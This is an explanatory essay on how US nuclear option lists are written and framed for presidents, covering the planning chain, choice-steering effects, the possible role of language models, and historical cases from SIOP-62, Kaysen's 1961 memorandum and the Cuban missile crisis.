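# Machine-generated option lists and leaders' nuclear choices

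## How a list of nuclear options is written and put before a president

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but officials, military planners and targeting staffs prepare strikes in advance, often years before any crisis. A president who had to decide would choose from these or ask for something new. An option is a described action, nuclear or not, that a leader could order. The option list, or menu, is the set of options that reaches the leader, and it is always shorter than the set of things the leader could in principle do. Soldiers call an option a "course of action" when they have worked it out in detail, with forces, timing and a purpose.

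Language models, AI systems trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language, can now produce a page of military options in seconds. A staff that used one might bring a leader kinds of action that nobody in the room had thought of, but it might also offer a dozen versions of the same strike. Knowing how people make these lists today makes it easier to judge both possibilities.

### From guidance to briefing

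*Strategic Weapons* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account of the process. The Pentagon gave the auditors briefings and information papers, which they checked against interviews, but did not show them the president's guidance or the war plan. The report therefore explains well who does what but gives little detail about what the plan contains.

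This section follows an invented option through the process. In it, the United States strikes an airfield with a single low-yield warhead in response to an enemy's use of one nuclear weapon against an American ally.

The process begins with presidential guidance, which sets out what nuclear weapons are for, which countries count as potential adversaries and what categories of target the United States should be able to destroy. The guidance in force in 2012 was a 2002 directive from President Bush, which also identified the scenarios that needed preplanned options and called for a plan structure that would avoid an "all-or-nothing" response. If the guidance doesn't include a scenario of limited nuclear attack on an ally, no one below the president has a clear mandate to plan an option such as an airfield strike.

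Presidential guidance also rules out whole categories of options. *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024) counts President Biden's guidance as the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War. The guidance remains secret, but the Pentagon had to give Congress a public summary, the *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (Department of Defense, 2024). According to the summary, the guidance "directly informs" the options that planners develop for the president. Planners may not rely on a "counter-value" approach, which means threatening cities and industry instead of military forces. The United States also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so planners should never draft options against those states.

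The secretary of defense then expands on the president's text. The 2008 version gave planning scenarios and objectives for particular countries, and policy on choosing targets and developing different types of attack option. Next the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, adds detail for the planners: constraints (things they must do), restraints (things they must not do) and damage criteria, which specify how much destruction puts a target out of action. Damage criteria can change the option. If the criterion for an airfield is demanding, one small warhead may not meet it. The planner will then add a second or choose a larger one, but the option may still be labeled "limited" when a president reads it.

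US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, uses the guidance to plan strikes. Its planners search a Defense Intelligence Agency database and pick the installations that fit the objectives. They assign weapons based on the guidance, the features of the target and, GAO notes, their own analysis. Then they write a detailed execution plan for each attack option and send the data to the Joint Staff and the military services for review.

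Lawyers also influence the options, but it is harder to tell at what point, because GAO's sequence has no separate legal stage. Biden required every nuclear plan to comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules on how states fight. A legal objection could remove the airfield option or move its aim point away from a nearby town, and a president would see only the result.

Approval runs through several layers of civilian officials. The president is told of significant changes to the guidance or the plan, and in 2008 the Pentagon ordered a briefing for White House officials after one revision. This is oversight of the plan as a whole, and GAO does not describe a president going through the options one at a time. Congress sees less. By law (text on govinfo), the secretary of defense briefs its defense committees once a year on nuclear strategy, plans and options.

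Officials also do not always update the layers of guidance together. When GAO reported in 2012, planners were still using the chairman's detailed instructions from 2004. Officials should have revised these after the secretary's 2008 guidance, but they waited for a policy review and then for a new presidential directive.

The upper part of the chain is under review again. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the review would examine "rationally employable, limited options", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Newsbomb's Greek-language summary of *Washington Times* reporting adds that it covers the president's guidance, the secretary's guidance and the responsibilities of Strategic Command's commander. Colby argued that the large strikes now available would either cause a catastrophe out of proportion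 to the dispute or, more plausibly, that political leaders would refuse to use them. In a letter that appears in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley object that weapons which leaders may see as more "usable" make nuclear war more likely. Colby and the senators both assume that the contents of the list change what a president does.

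### Minutes, days or weeks

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens to the list in a crisis. Congress ordered the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Chambers, Warden and colleagues drew on 33 interviews with experts and current and former officials, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they concede that many of their conclusions are subjective. In their account, advisers move back and forth between working out what has happened and developing courses of action, so the list changes as their understanding does. They reject the familiar sequence in which an attack leads to a menu, then a choice, then a launch, and they treat a nuclear order as only one way for the process to end.

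Strategic Command keeps a set of plans that vary by objective and timeframe, and a president with almost no time would most likely choose from those. With more time, the president could ask Strategic Command and the regional commands, which run US forces in places such as Europe and the Pacific, to adapt a plan or write a new one. The Pentagon calls the advance work deliberate planning and the work done during a crisis adaptive planning.

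In 2019, adaptive planning was weak at the regional commands. They had given little priority since the Cold War to planning nuclear and conventional operations together, and Chambers and colleagues judged them less prepared to write courses of action involving nuclear weapons. A hurried staff would have been least ready to write an option such as a conventional attack on the airfield paired with a nuclear alert. Biden's guidance later required planners to integrate non-nuclear forces where they could help.

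The setting affects how the options sound. In an emergency, the president joins a conference by voice or video, with a military aide at hand. Conference managers have made the scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation, and Chambers and colleagues wanted further changes to bridge the gap between military language and an elected official's. Given more time, the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, would normally take over. In either setting, the president has to approve a nuclear strike in more operational detail than almost any other military action, since in ordinary war a president sets objectives and leaves the method to commanders. Most of the senior advisers likely to be on the call have had very little exposure to the process, so few would be well placed to notice that something was missing.

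To save time, the study proposes a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary that would record in advance which types of response a president would be likely to consider and which he or she would not. Staffs would also begin a crisis with some options already excluded, based on a preference the president had formed in calmer circumstances.

The time a president has to decide depends on what has happened, and is shortest after a warning of a massive attack on US nuclear forces. Missiles in silos cannot be moved, and a president who wanted to launch them before they were lost would have "a limited number of minutes". Chambers and colleagues call this the least likely of the cases they consider. Submarines at sea would survive, and a president can always decline to launch. The warning may also be false. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer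 chip caused the system to display a Soviet attack. Staff caught those errors, and every other false missile warning to date, before a president faced a decision.

After an enemy's limited use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, pressure would build over hours or a few days, without a fixed deadline. Time limits are often even looser when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first. Clear warning that North Korea was about to launch might leave only minutes or hours, but intelligence about an adversary's intentions is often far more ambiguous, and then the fear that waiting will make things worse pushes a president to act. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, gives a range of minutes to days or weeks for nuclear decisions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

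Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority in situations that are not time critical" in *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. He wants procedures to require consultation with the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. This consultation would also give more people the chance to ask for another option.

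### Five ways a list steers a choice

The simplest way to steer a president's choice is to leave an option out. A parent who asks a child whether she wants peas or carrots has excluded "no vegetables" without having to refuse it. A president shown three sizes of nuclear strike may not notice that a conventional reply is missing, or that waiting two days is also an option.

An author can also combine separate actions into one option. If planners add strikes on the enemy's command posts to the airfield strike, the president must choose both or neither. SIOP-62, the first US Single Integrated Operational Plan for strategic nuclear war, combined targets on a far larger scale.

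How an option looks also depends on what else is on the list. A cinema that sells small popcorn for $4 and large for $8 will sell more of the large if it adds a medium at $7.50. This works even if hardly anyone buys the medium, because it makes the large look like a bargain. Psychologists call such an entry a decoy. The general habit of judging an option against the others is called comparative evaluation, and experimenters have tested it with nuclear options too. A strike with five warheads seems restrained next to one with two hundred, but not next to a naval blockade.

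The order and wording of a list can affect a choice even when the facts on it stay the same. Framing is the effect that different descriptions of the same facts have on people's choices. Shoppers, for example, think better of minced beef labelled "80 per cent lean" than of the same beef labelled "20 per cent fat". A briefing might describe the same strike as "a proportionate response" or "a nuclear explosion four miles from a town". Anchoring is the influence of the first figure or proposal someone sees on their later judgements. A used-car buyer, for example, haggles down from the asking price even after deciding that it is absurd. The strike listed first may similarly become the standard by which a president judges the others.

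Finally, an adviser can mention an option and declare it infeasible. When a commander reports that the forces cannot be ready, a president has little way to check. The report will often be true, because US nuclear bombers are not on day-to-day alert and need time to prepare, so on very short notice only land-based missiles and submarines on patrol can strike. But "cannot" may mean that the forces cannot be ready by a certain time, that they cannot achieve the specified level of damage, or that the commander would rather not use the option, and only further questions will show which.

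### What "machine-generated" covers

A staff could hand any of four jobs to a machine while keeping the rest. A system can draft options from a description of the crisis, screen out those that break a rule or need forces that are unavailable, rank the remaining options against an objective, and write the summary. For example, an officer might write every option by hand and use a language model only to shorten twelve pages to half a page. That half page may be all the president reads, even though summarizing looks like the most clerical of the four jobs.

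Public evidence suggests that machines are still some way from doing this work. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He worried more about indirect routes. For example, an analyst might use a language model for an apparently unrelated assessment, which then feeds into nuclear planning without attribution to the model. He wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear courses of action. US policy under Biden was to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. An officer who reads and approves a machine's draft would seem to satisfy that wording.

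There are good reasons to expect machine drafting to widen the list. Staffs are short of time when the list matters most, so they fall back on prewritten plans. They are also specialized. Strategic Command knows nuclear strikes, regional commands know conventional forces, and diplomats know what an adversary might accept, so options that combine these areas take longest to write. A system that could combine them in a few minutes might offer a mixed or non-nuclear option to a president who would otherwise have seen only strikes. It has no career to protect and no service's weapons to promote, and it could supply more options at any hour if a president asked.

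Language models may instead narrow the range of options, because they learn from existing text and tend towards what is common in it. A request for ten options may produce the familiar strike at ten different sizes. Such a list could be worse than a short one, because a leader who has read ten entries will think the staff has considered everything. Anchoring makes the problem worse if officers edit a machine's draft instead of writing their own. So does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which Shanahan expects to be strongest under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. If a system also screens and ranks options, it may reject one before anyone who could object sees it.

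Much of the disagreement is about breadth, meaning how many different kinds of action a list contains rather than how many entries it has. A list with a strike, a blockade and a private message to the other side is broader than a list of ten strikes that differ only in yield. Measuring breadth, for machines or staffs, requires seeing the lists they produce, and nuclear option lists are mostly secret.

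## The first US nuclear war plan and an outside alternative, 1960–1961

President Kennedy's nuclear options from 1961 are among the few that outsiders can now read. On 13 September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on SIOP-62, the war plan named for fiscal year 1962. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, later pressed the government to declassify most of the briefing and published it in 1987. Researchers have since obtained papers by the plan's writers and by a White House aide who thought an alternative was needed.

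### Who wrote the plan

*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), the text of Lemnitzer's briefing, opens with the problem of duplicated targeting. In early 1960, Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber and missile force, planned to strike about half of the targets on American schedules, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned to strike the rest. More than one commander often had an interest in the same target, and conferences and coordination centres in England and Hawaii had failed to resolve the overlap.

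*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, shows that the services disagreed bitterly about who should write a single plan. The Air Force wanted the head of Strategic Air Command to draw up both the target list and the plan. It argued that whoever kept the list "must have immediately available electronic computing machines of considerable capacity", which Strategic Air Command had. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told President Eisenhower in August 1960 that the Joint Chiefs would struggle to review a list and a plan that another agency had made. Eisenhower sympathized with some of this but backed the Air Force's candidate, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command. Power became director of a new joint planning staff at his headquarters near Omaha.

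Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, apparently gave Strategic Air Command the job of writing the target list in significant part because of an exaggerated claim about its use of computers. In October a Navy inquiry concluded that the command used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work and that its staff did the rest by hand.

By then the guidance had settled which kinds of targets to strike. In a study known as No. 2009, a subcommittee of the National Security Council compared three ways to retaliate against the Soviet Union and its allies: strike military targets, strike cities and industry, or strike an "optimum mix" of both. It concluded that only the mix would let the United States "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his diary that prevailing in this sense would mean killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million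 Chinese. Eisenhower approved the mix on 12 February 1960 and required at least a 75 per cent assurance that the necessary weapons would reach their release points. The Joint Chiefs turned his decision into a targeting policy that August. Power's staff therefore had no mandate to draft a military-only attack or, since the policy covered only the initial attack, to plan a reserve.

The staff finished the plan in about four months. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved it on 2 December 1960, and it took effect the following April. The staff had started from a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets, cut it to 3,729 installations, and grouped those into 1,060 aim points, since one weapon could often destroy several neighboring sites. With full preparation, 2,244 aircraft and missiles would have carried 3,267 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

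*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a White House critique, gives the official estimates of how many people the plan would kill. The forces on alert would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 per cent, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. In China the figures were 10 and 16 per cent. Planners considered only blast when they calculated damage to targets. Several senior officers criticized this because it led planners to assign more weapons than they needed. By the planners' criteria, a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with a single 22-kiloton bomb, required three 80-kiloton weapons.

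Eisenhower told his naval aide that Kistiakowsky's report on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he was about to leave office. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Burr retells, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. Power reportedly answered that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan".

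### Fourteen options, one target list

Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the plan contained 14 options. Option 1 was to launch the forces on alert, which were 1,004 aircraft and missiles with 1,685 weapons. Each later option added forces made ready by longer preparation. One hour added 95 aircraft and missiles, and six hours, under Option 7, brought the total to 1,658. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours and used the entire force. The 654 aircraft and missiles added between Options 1 and 7 would have been sent against the same enemies for the same purpose. They would have reached further down the target list and struck many of the first targets again in case earlier weapons had failed.

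The number of options varies with the document. Kaysen counted 16, the same number given in the questions that Kennedy sent to Power. Kaysen's table has separate entries for 20 and 28 hours of preparation, which the briefing seems to have merged into its last option. Kaysen wrote that the entries referred only to the number of weapons the United States could have ready by a given hour, not to "alternative strategies".

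A president could not have chosen freely even among these entries. The amount of warning would have determined how many forces were ready. Under the briefing's procedure, the president would authorize an attack and say what to hold back, and the Joint Chiefs would then name the option and the hour of execution. The plan's 14 options were therefore not 14 decisions open to the president, though an official who heard the number might reasonably have thought so. The president could decide whether to attack, and whether before or after a Soviet strike. He could also spare some or all of the Soviet Union's European allies, except for their air defenses, although the planners advised him not to remove parts of the attack.

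### The case against taking the plan apart

Lemnitzer acknowledged that the plan could be cut down. Bombers would fly under "positive control", meaning that crews would turn back unless ordered to continue. The president could in principle withhold strikes on any category of target, including cities. But Lemnitzer advised against executing only part of the plan, warning that it would involve "certain grave risks".

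He gave several reasons, and the most technical concerned timing. The first weapons would destroy the air defenses around the edge of the Soviet bloc and open corridors for the bombers behind them. Removing early strikes would expose later crews to defenses that the plan assumed were gone. The staff could not rework the plan quickly after the order to execute it. Most of the weapons a president held back might also be destroyed before he could use them.

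Lemnitzer also doubted that restraint would achieve much. About 800 of roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many lay near cities. The Soviets might not be able to distinguish an attack on military targets from a total attack, even if Washington told them which it was. Fallout would still kill "many millions". Some Soviet weapons would reach the United States anyway, and the plan already assigned so much to Soviet nuclear forces that adding more might not reduce the damage. Finally, he argued that commanders would need a simple response after a Soviet attack had wrecked American communications, and that a plan with an "excessive number of options" might fail when the country most needed it.

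Some of these arguments were strong. Communications were vulnerable, and an officer coordinating thousands of weapons had good reason to fear a last-minute change. But the claim that the Soviets could not recognize restraint depended on the size of the plan. An attack on 800 military aim points might well have looked like total war, while an attack on a tenth as many might not have. The planners had not drafted a smaller attack for comparison.

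### Kennedy's questions

The possibility of using nuclear weapons first had come up in Kennedy's meetings all summer. On 20 July 1961, according to a document published by The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence chiefs presented plans for a surprise attack to the National Security Council, and Kennedy asked about timing and effects. A week later he told the Joint Chiefs that in a war in Central Europe the critical point would be to use nuclear weapons at a crucial moment before the other side did, and he asked whether he could make that decision without letting the enemy know. The notes are in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

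Six days after the SIOP-62 briefing, Kennedy sent Power a list of questions that General Maxwell Taylor, his personal military adviser, had given him and suggested he forward. Taylor sent the questions to Lemnitzer in his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. The released copy puts the word "options" in quotation marks, and a censor has deleted the words that follow. Kennedy asked whether planners could exclude whole areas from attack, and at what risk. He also asked whether he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, and whether he could hold back the second, third and fourth weapons aimed at a target that the first had already destroyed. Another question was what would happen if the alert force took off on a false alarm.

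Taylor expected officers to reply that flexibility would reduce military effectiveness. In his covering paper, he advised the president to find out "whether the reduction is so serious as practically to eliminate the option".

Kennedy met Power the next day, and the surviving notes contain almost no answers. Power said that American cameras had usefully photographed only a tenth of Soviet territory and had already found 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles, so there might be many more. He recommended new U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. He also said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first.

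Lemnitzer replied in writing on 11 October, calling SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). He accepted the need for flexibility and controlled response but said that American forces were too vulnerable. Weapons that might not survive an attack had to be used early, which left little room to hold any back. He promised that the next plan would have important elements of flexibility.

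### What the next plan changed

SIOP-63 is a good test of the planners' case because the same staff wrote it under the same director, with no increase in authorized strength. *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (Strategic Air Command, 1964), a formerly top secret official account, covers the work from the first proposals to the finished plan.

In February 1961 Power told the Joint Chiefs that the old guidance was adequate, and in July he offered to start the next plan from it. When the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked for a wider range of choices, the Joint Chiefs pointed to the "sizable list" of options and flexible features already in their plans. The Navy and the Pacific and Atlantic commands had complained for months that the plan was too destructive, but this had little effect on the staff's methods.

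The list changed when other people wrote the guidance. McNamara sent the Joint Chiefs a new draft in October, mainly the work of Alain Enthoven, a civilian in his office. The final version reached Omaha on 30 October. It divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered the Soviet bloc's nuclear delivery forces, Task II other military targets outside major urban areas, and Task III military forces inside cities along with selected industry and government controls. Planners had to limit harm to people and industry in the first two. The guidance then combined the tasks into five options:

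| SIOP-63 option | When the United States would attack | Tasks carried out | Forces kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected enemy attack | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | Before an expected enemy attack | I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | After warning that an attack was under way | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | After warning that an attack was under way | I and II | Those for Task III |
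| V | After warning that an attack was under way | I, II and III | None specified |

The word "option" now referred to the purpose of an attack. A president could also exempt China or any of the Soviet Union's allies from attack, as Shoup had wanted.

The staff needed about eight months, twice as long as for the first plan, because they had to give many aircraft different targets under different options. They worked longer days, and the Joint Chiefs approved the new plan on 19 June 1962, nine months after Lemnitzer had warned Kennedy about adding too many choices. It took effect on 1 August. Planners could evidently separate the attacks if they had the instructions and time to do it in advance. Lemnitzer may still have been right on the narrower point that nobody could safely separate the attacks in SIOP-62 after the order to execute it.

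Even with SIOP-63, Vice Admiral Edward Parker, who had been Power's deputy, doubted that communications would hold up under nuclear attack and preferred to trust commanders in the field. Missiles were too few, and too urgently needed at the start, to serve as a protected reserve. Even after reducing weapon yields and raising the height of explosions, the staff still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' fallout limits for neutral, friendly and satellite countries in some cases.

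Some of the new options existed mainly on paper. Lemnitzer strongly criticized Option III, the military-only reply to an attack, and doubted that anyone would ever execute it. The guidance described its use as a remote possibility, so the planners assigned forces to it last. Where the options competed for forces, Option V, the full attack, took priority. According to the official history, the plan offered as many as 4,000 courses of action. An insider whom Burr quotes described it as "five choices for massive retaliation". The two descriptions are compatible. The 4,000 presumably come from combining the five options with the countries and forces that a president could leave out, and even Option I was an attack on the nuclear forces of the whole Soviet bloc.

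In November 1962, the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that a significant departure from SIOP-63 was "neither necessary nor desirable" in the next plan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the SIOP briefings. The basic structure survived until the 1970s, when the Nixon and Carter administrations pressed for much smaller strikes.

### An economist's alternative

Carl Kaysen had written his critique before Kennedy heard the SIOP-62 briefing. He was a 41-year-old Harvard economist on the staff of McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. When his memorandum reached the Joint Staff, an officer wrote a short biography of him that noted his wartime service in intelligence and his "considerable status and influence". Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, had urged Kaysen in July to draw the president's attention to planning for general war, but Kaysen was not on Power's planning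 staff and did not work from its guidance.

Kaysen wrote during the Berlin crisis. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded that the West settle the status of Germany and West Berlin by December, and in August the Berlin Wall went up. If the Soviets blocked access to West Berlin, the United States and its allies planned to send increasingly strong ground forces. Soviet forces could defeat each one with a larger force, so Kennedy might have to choose between losing West Berlin and starting a general war. SIOP-62 was the only plan for that war, and Kaysen asked whether its attack, which was expected to kill half the Soviet population, was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack".

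Kaysen also worried about a false alarm. Bombers took about six hours to reach the line where they would turn back without further orders. If the president recalled them there, they would need about eight more hours on the ground before they could fly again. By the time of the recall, a third of the force would be in the air near the line, and another 22 per cent would have taken off behind it. Kaysen feared that leaders would refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because a recall would leave the country weaker at the worst moment.

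His alternative was a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases that the bombers would need to reach American targets, and 16 points at eight suspected missile sites. He proposed to use bombers because American missiles were few, unreliable and hard to time.

Planners usually solved such a problem by sending many bombers, which would alert the enemy. Kaysen reduced the number step by step, and Taylor's aide, Major William Y. Smith, set out the calculation in a summary of the memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published as *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Strikes on the staging bases could wait for an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. About a third of those were close enough to another point for one bomber to hit both, which reduced the number of bombers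 needed by 21, to 41. All 41 would have to reach their first targets, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers sent would be lost on the way, which raised the number to 55.

The bombers would spread out and cross the Soviet frontier at low altitude. According to a July 1961 intelligence estimate, Soviet air defenses would lose most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. Explosions in the air would produce less fallout than explosions on the ground. Kaysen estimated Soviet deaths in the initial raid at under a million and "probably not much more than 500,000".

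Most American forces would stay in reserve. Washington would tell Khrushchev that it had struck only military targets, that Soviet cities would remain safe if he spared American ones, and that it was ready to offer terms. Kaysen attached a draft order for Kennedy to send, asking the military to develop such plans and report progress by 25 September. Planners would have to estimate Soviet, American and allied casualties for each plan, and state how confident they were about the Soviet forces that would survive. Kaysen observed that planners customarily left casualties and damage to the United States and its allies out of the official evaluations of SIOP-62, although they expected at least 16 million American casualties.

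### How firm the numbers were

Kaysen acknowledged weak points in his plan. The Soviets might have more missile sites than he assumed, move their bombers to other bases or keep some in the air. Their submarines could be within range of the United States. He called his allowance for lost bombers "quite arbitrary" and said that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether American crews were capable of the raid. He wrote that it remained "a matter of speculation" whether the Soviets would respond to the offer with restraint.

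Even after a small failure, a Soviet reply of only a few megatons against cities could have killed between 5 and 13 million Americans, because a handful of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. The figure of 500,000 Soviet deaths covered only the first wave. It excluded the follow-on attacks, which Kaysen had not worked out but regarded as necessary to catch whatever the first wave missed.

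Intelligence about Soviet missiles was the most obvious target for critics. A national estimate issued on 21 September put the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers at 10 to 25, which fit Kaysen's assumptions. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50. On 20 September, Power had told Kennedy that most of the Soviet Union remained unseen, though Lemnitzer and Taylor disputed his reading of the photographs. If Power was right, the bombers would have destroyed only the known sites, and the others could still have fired.

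Western Europe was harder to protect. According to the same estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries. Kaysen left these out of the first wave. He suggested that American fighters in Europe and naval aircraft could strike them immediately afterwards, or that the threat to Soviet cities might be enough to deter the Soviets from firing them. Kennedy asked Power whether adding those missiles to the targets would make the attack so large that it lost surprise. If so, the allies whom the attack was supposed to defend would have borne much of the risk.

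### A wider list, and a way to start a war

Kaysen drafted a plan for an attack that Power's staff, working from Eisenhower's guidance, had no reason to write. Producing it took an outside critic with access to the same intelligence but a different objective. Because the attack was a nuclear first strike, a list that included it would have been broader than SIOP-62 but would also have contained a more tempting way to begin a nuclear war.

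Kaysen's argument drew much of its force from the comparison with SIOP-62. "The choice may not be between 'go' and 'no-go'", he wrote; it might be between his raid and SIOP-62. A raid that killed half a million people looked moderate next to a plan that would kill half the Soviet population, but it was still a surprise attack, far worse than a longer standoff over Berlin or a bad settlement. Perhaps hundreds of thousands would die in the first hour, with no assurance that the war would stop there. SIOP-62 was the relevant comparison because Kaysen assumed that war might come anyway. If it had, his option could have saved tens of millions of lives. But the option could have led to more deaths if its existence had made Kennedy readier to send the ground forces, or to treat their defeat as a reason to go nuclear.

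Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the memorandum on 19 September, but the notes of the meeting with Power the next day do not mention the proposal. Historians have not found the progress report that Kaysen wanted by 25 September. In his October reply, Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, which was already part of American planning, but he did not offer a smaller plan. Burr interprets this as a tacit rejection. That left Kennedy with SIOP-62, and it is uncertain whether Taylor told him about Lemnitzer's reply.

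SIOP-63's Option I resembled Kaysen's proposal in outline. Both called for striking nuclear forces first, sparing cities and holding the remaining US weapons in reserve. But Option I covered the whole Soviet bloc unless the president exempted some countries. The resemblance does not prove that Kaysen influenced the plan, because civilians in the Pentagon had been drafting similar language before he wrote.

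Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961. By then he and Kennedy had begun writing to each other privately in search of an accommodation, an option that neither Lemnitzer's briefing nor Kaysen's memorandum included.

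## How the options were drawn up in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Kennedy had received SIOP-62 as a finished plan, but in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 his advisers wrote his options in the week he had to choose one. Kennedy secretly recorded several of the meetings, and officials kept drafts and minutes, so outsiders can follow some of the options from first mention to final paper.

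On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads about 1,100 miles. Kennedy had said publicly in September that the United States would act if such weapons appeared there. He learned of the photographs on the morning of 16 October and called in a group of advisers, which became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They met in secret until 22 October, when he went on television to announce a naval blockade.

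### 16 October: air strikes, then a blockade

The first morning's discussion ended with two assignments, according to Naftali and Zelikow's edited transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The Pentagon would study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, and the State Department would work out how to act without surprising allies and losing their support. After lunch Kennedy showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, and said he supposed the alternatives were to "go in by air and wipe them out" or to make the weapons inoperable some other way. Stevenson urged him to explore a peaceful solution first.

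Several groups worked separately that afternoon. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, asked officials whether Cuban exiles could attack the missile sites, and they seemed to agree that this was not feasible. At the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs met the commanders who would carry out an attack. In a note to its published transcript, the State Department (1996) reports that they agreed to recommend hitting all significant military targets in Cuba, not just the missiles. McNamara attended part of that meeting. In the 40 minutes before he returned to the White House, he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, sketched three courses of action.

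When the advisers met again at 6:30, Kennedy asked about "the military thing". McNamara said pilots could attack the missile sites alone, the sites and the MiG fighters, those plus airfields and nuclear storage, or progressively larger sets of targets.

McNamara then presented three courses he had sketched with Gilpatric. One was a purely political approach to Castro and Khrushchev, which he expected to fail and to make military action almost impossible afterwards. Another was an attack on Cuba, of any size. The group had not discussed the remaining course, which lay between these two. The United States would announce constant surveillance of Cuba, blockade offensive weapons, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made an offensive move. Bundy, startled, asked, "Attack who?" McNamara admitted that the idea had major defects, and the conversation returned to air strikes.

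Later in the meeting Kennedy numbered the military choices. Option one was a strike on the missiles, option two was a strike on the aircraft as well, and option three was an invasion. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, soon pointed out that pilots would also have to destroy the antiaircraft missile sites. Taylor, by now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that reaching the airfields would require hitting some of those sites. Kennedy added the sites to option two. Near the end, he asked Vice President Johnson to comment on options one and two, both of which were strikes.

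After Kennedy left the room, the recorder kept running while McNamara, Bundy, George Ball of the State Department and a few others went on working. McNamara developed the blockade option in more detail. The Navy would search every ship and fire on any that refused to stop. If the Soviets or Cubans prepared to launch the missiles, the United States would answer with a "full nuclear strike" on the Soviet Union. McNamara did not think the missiles created a military problem, but Kennedy had promised to act, and McNamara wanted an action that would meet the promise. Ball wondered whether a blockade might involve the United States more deeply than a strike. McNamara conceded that it might, and that the option didn't look very acceptable. "But wait until you work on the others", he said.

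That remark is an example of comparative evaluation, and McNamara gave the group more to compare. He asked how many sorties (flights by a single aircraft) each size of strike would need. He explained that he did not consider all of these strikes reasonable alternatives but wanted to give the president an order of magnitude. Bundy agreed that they would not be realistic. An unrealistic option can act as a decoy whatever its author intends, although nothing on the tape suggests that McNamara meant to push Kennedy towards another option.

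### 17 and 18 October: four tracks become two

By the next day, Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, had written a list of four "tracks" in *Summary of Agreed Facts and Premises* (Sorensen 1962).

| Track | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Political pressure and a warning | An air strike if the reply was unsatisfactory |
| B | An air strike without warning | Messages explaining its limited purpose |
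| C | Political pressure and a warning | A total naval blockade |
| D | Full-scale invasion | None stated |

In about a day, the blockade had gone from McNamara's sketch to one of four main courses. Sorensen also noted a commando raid by helicopter, which the group had not yet considered. Bundy had suggested a similar idea using paratroopers the previous evening, but called it probably bad. Sorensen wrote that every track had obvious disadvantages, "but none others as yet occur".

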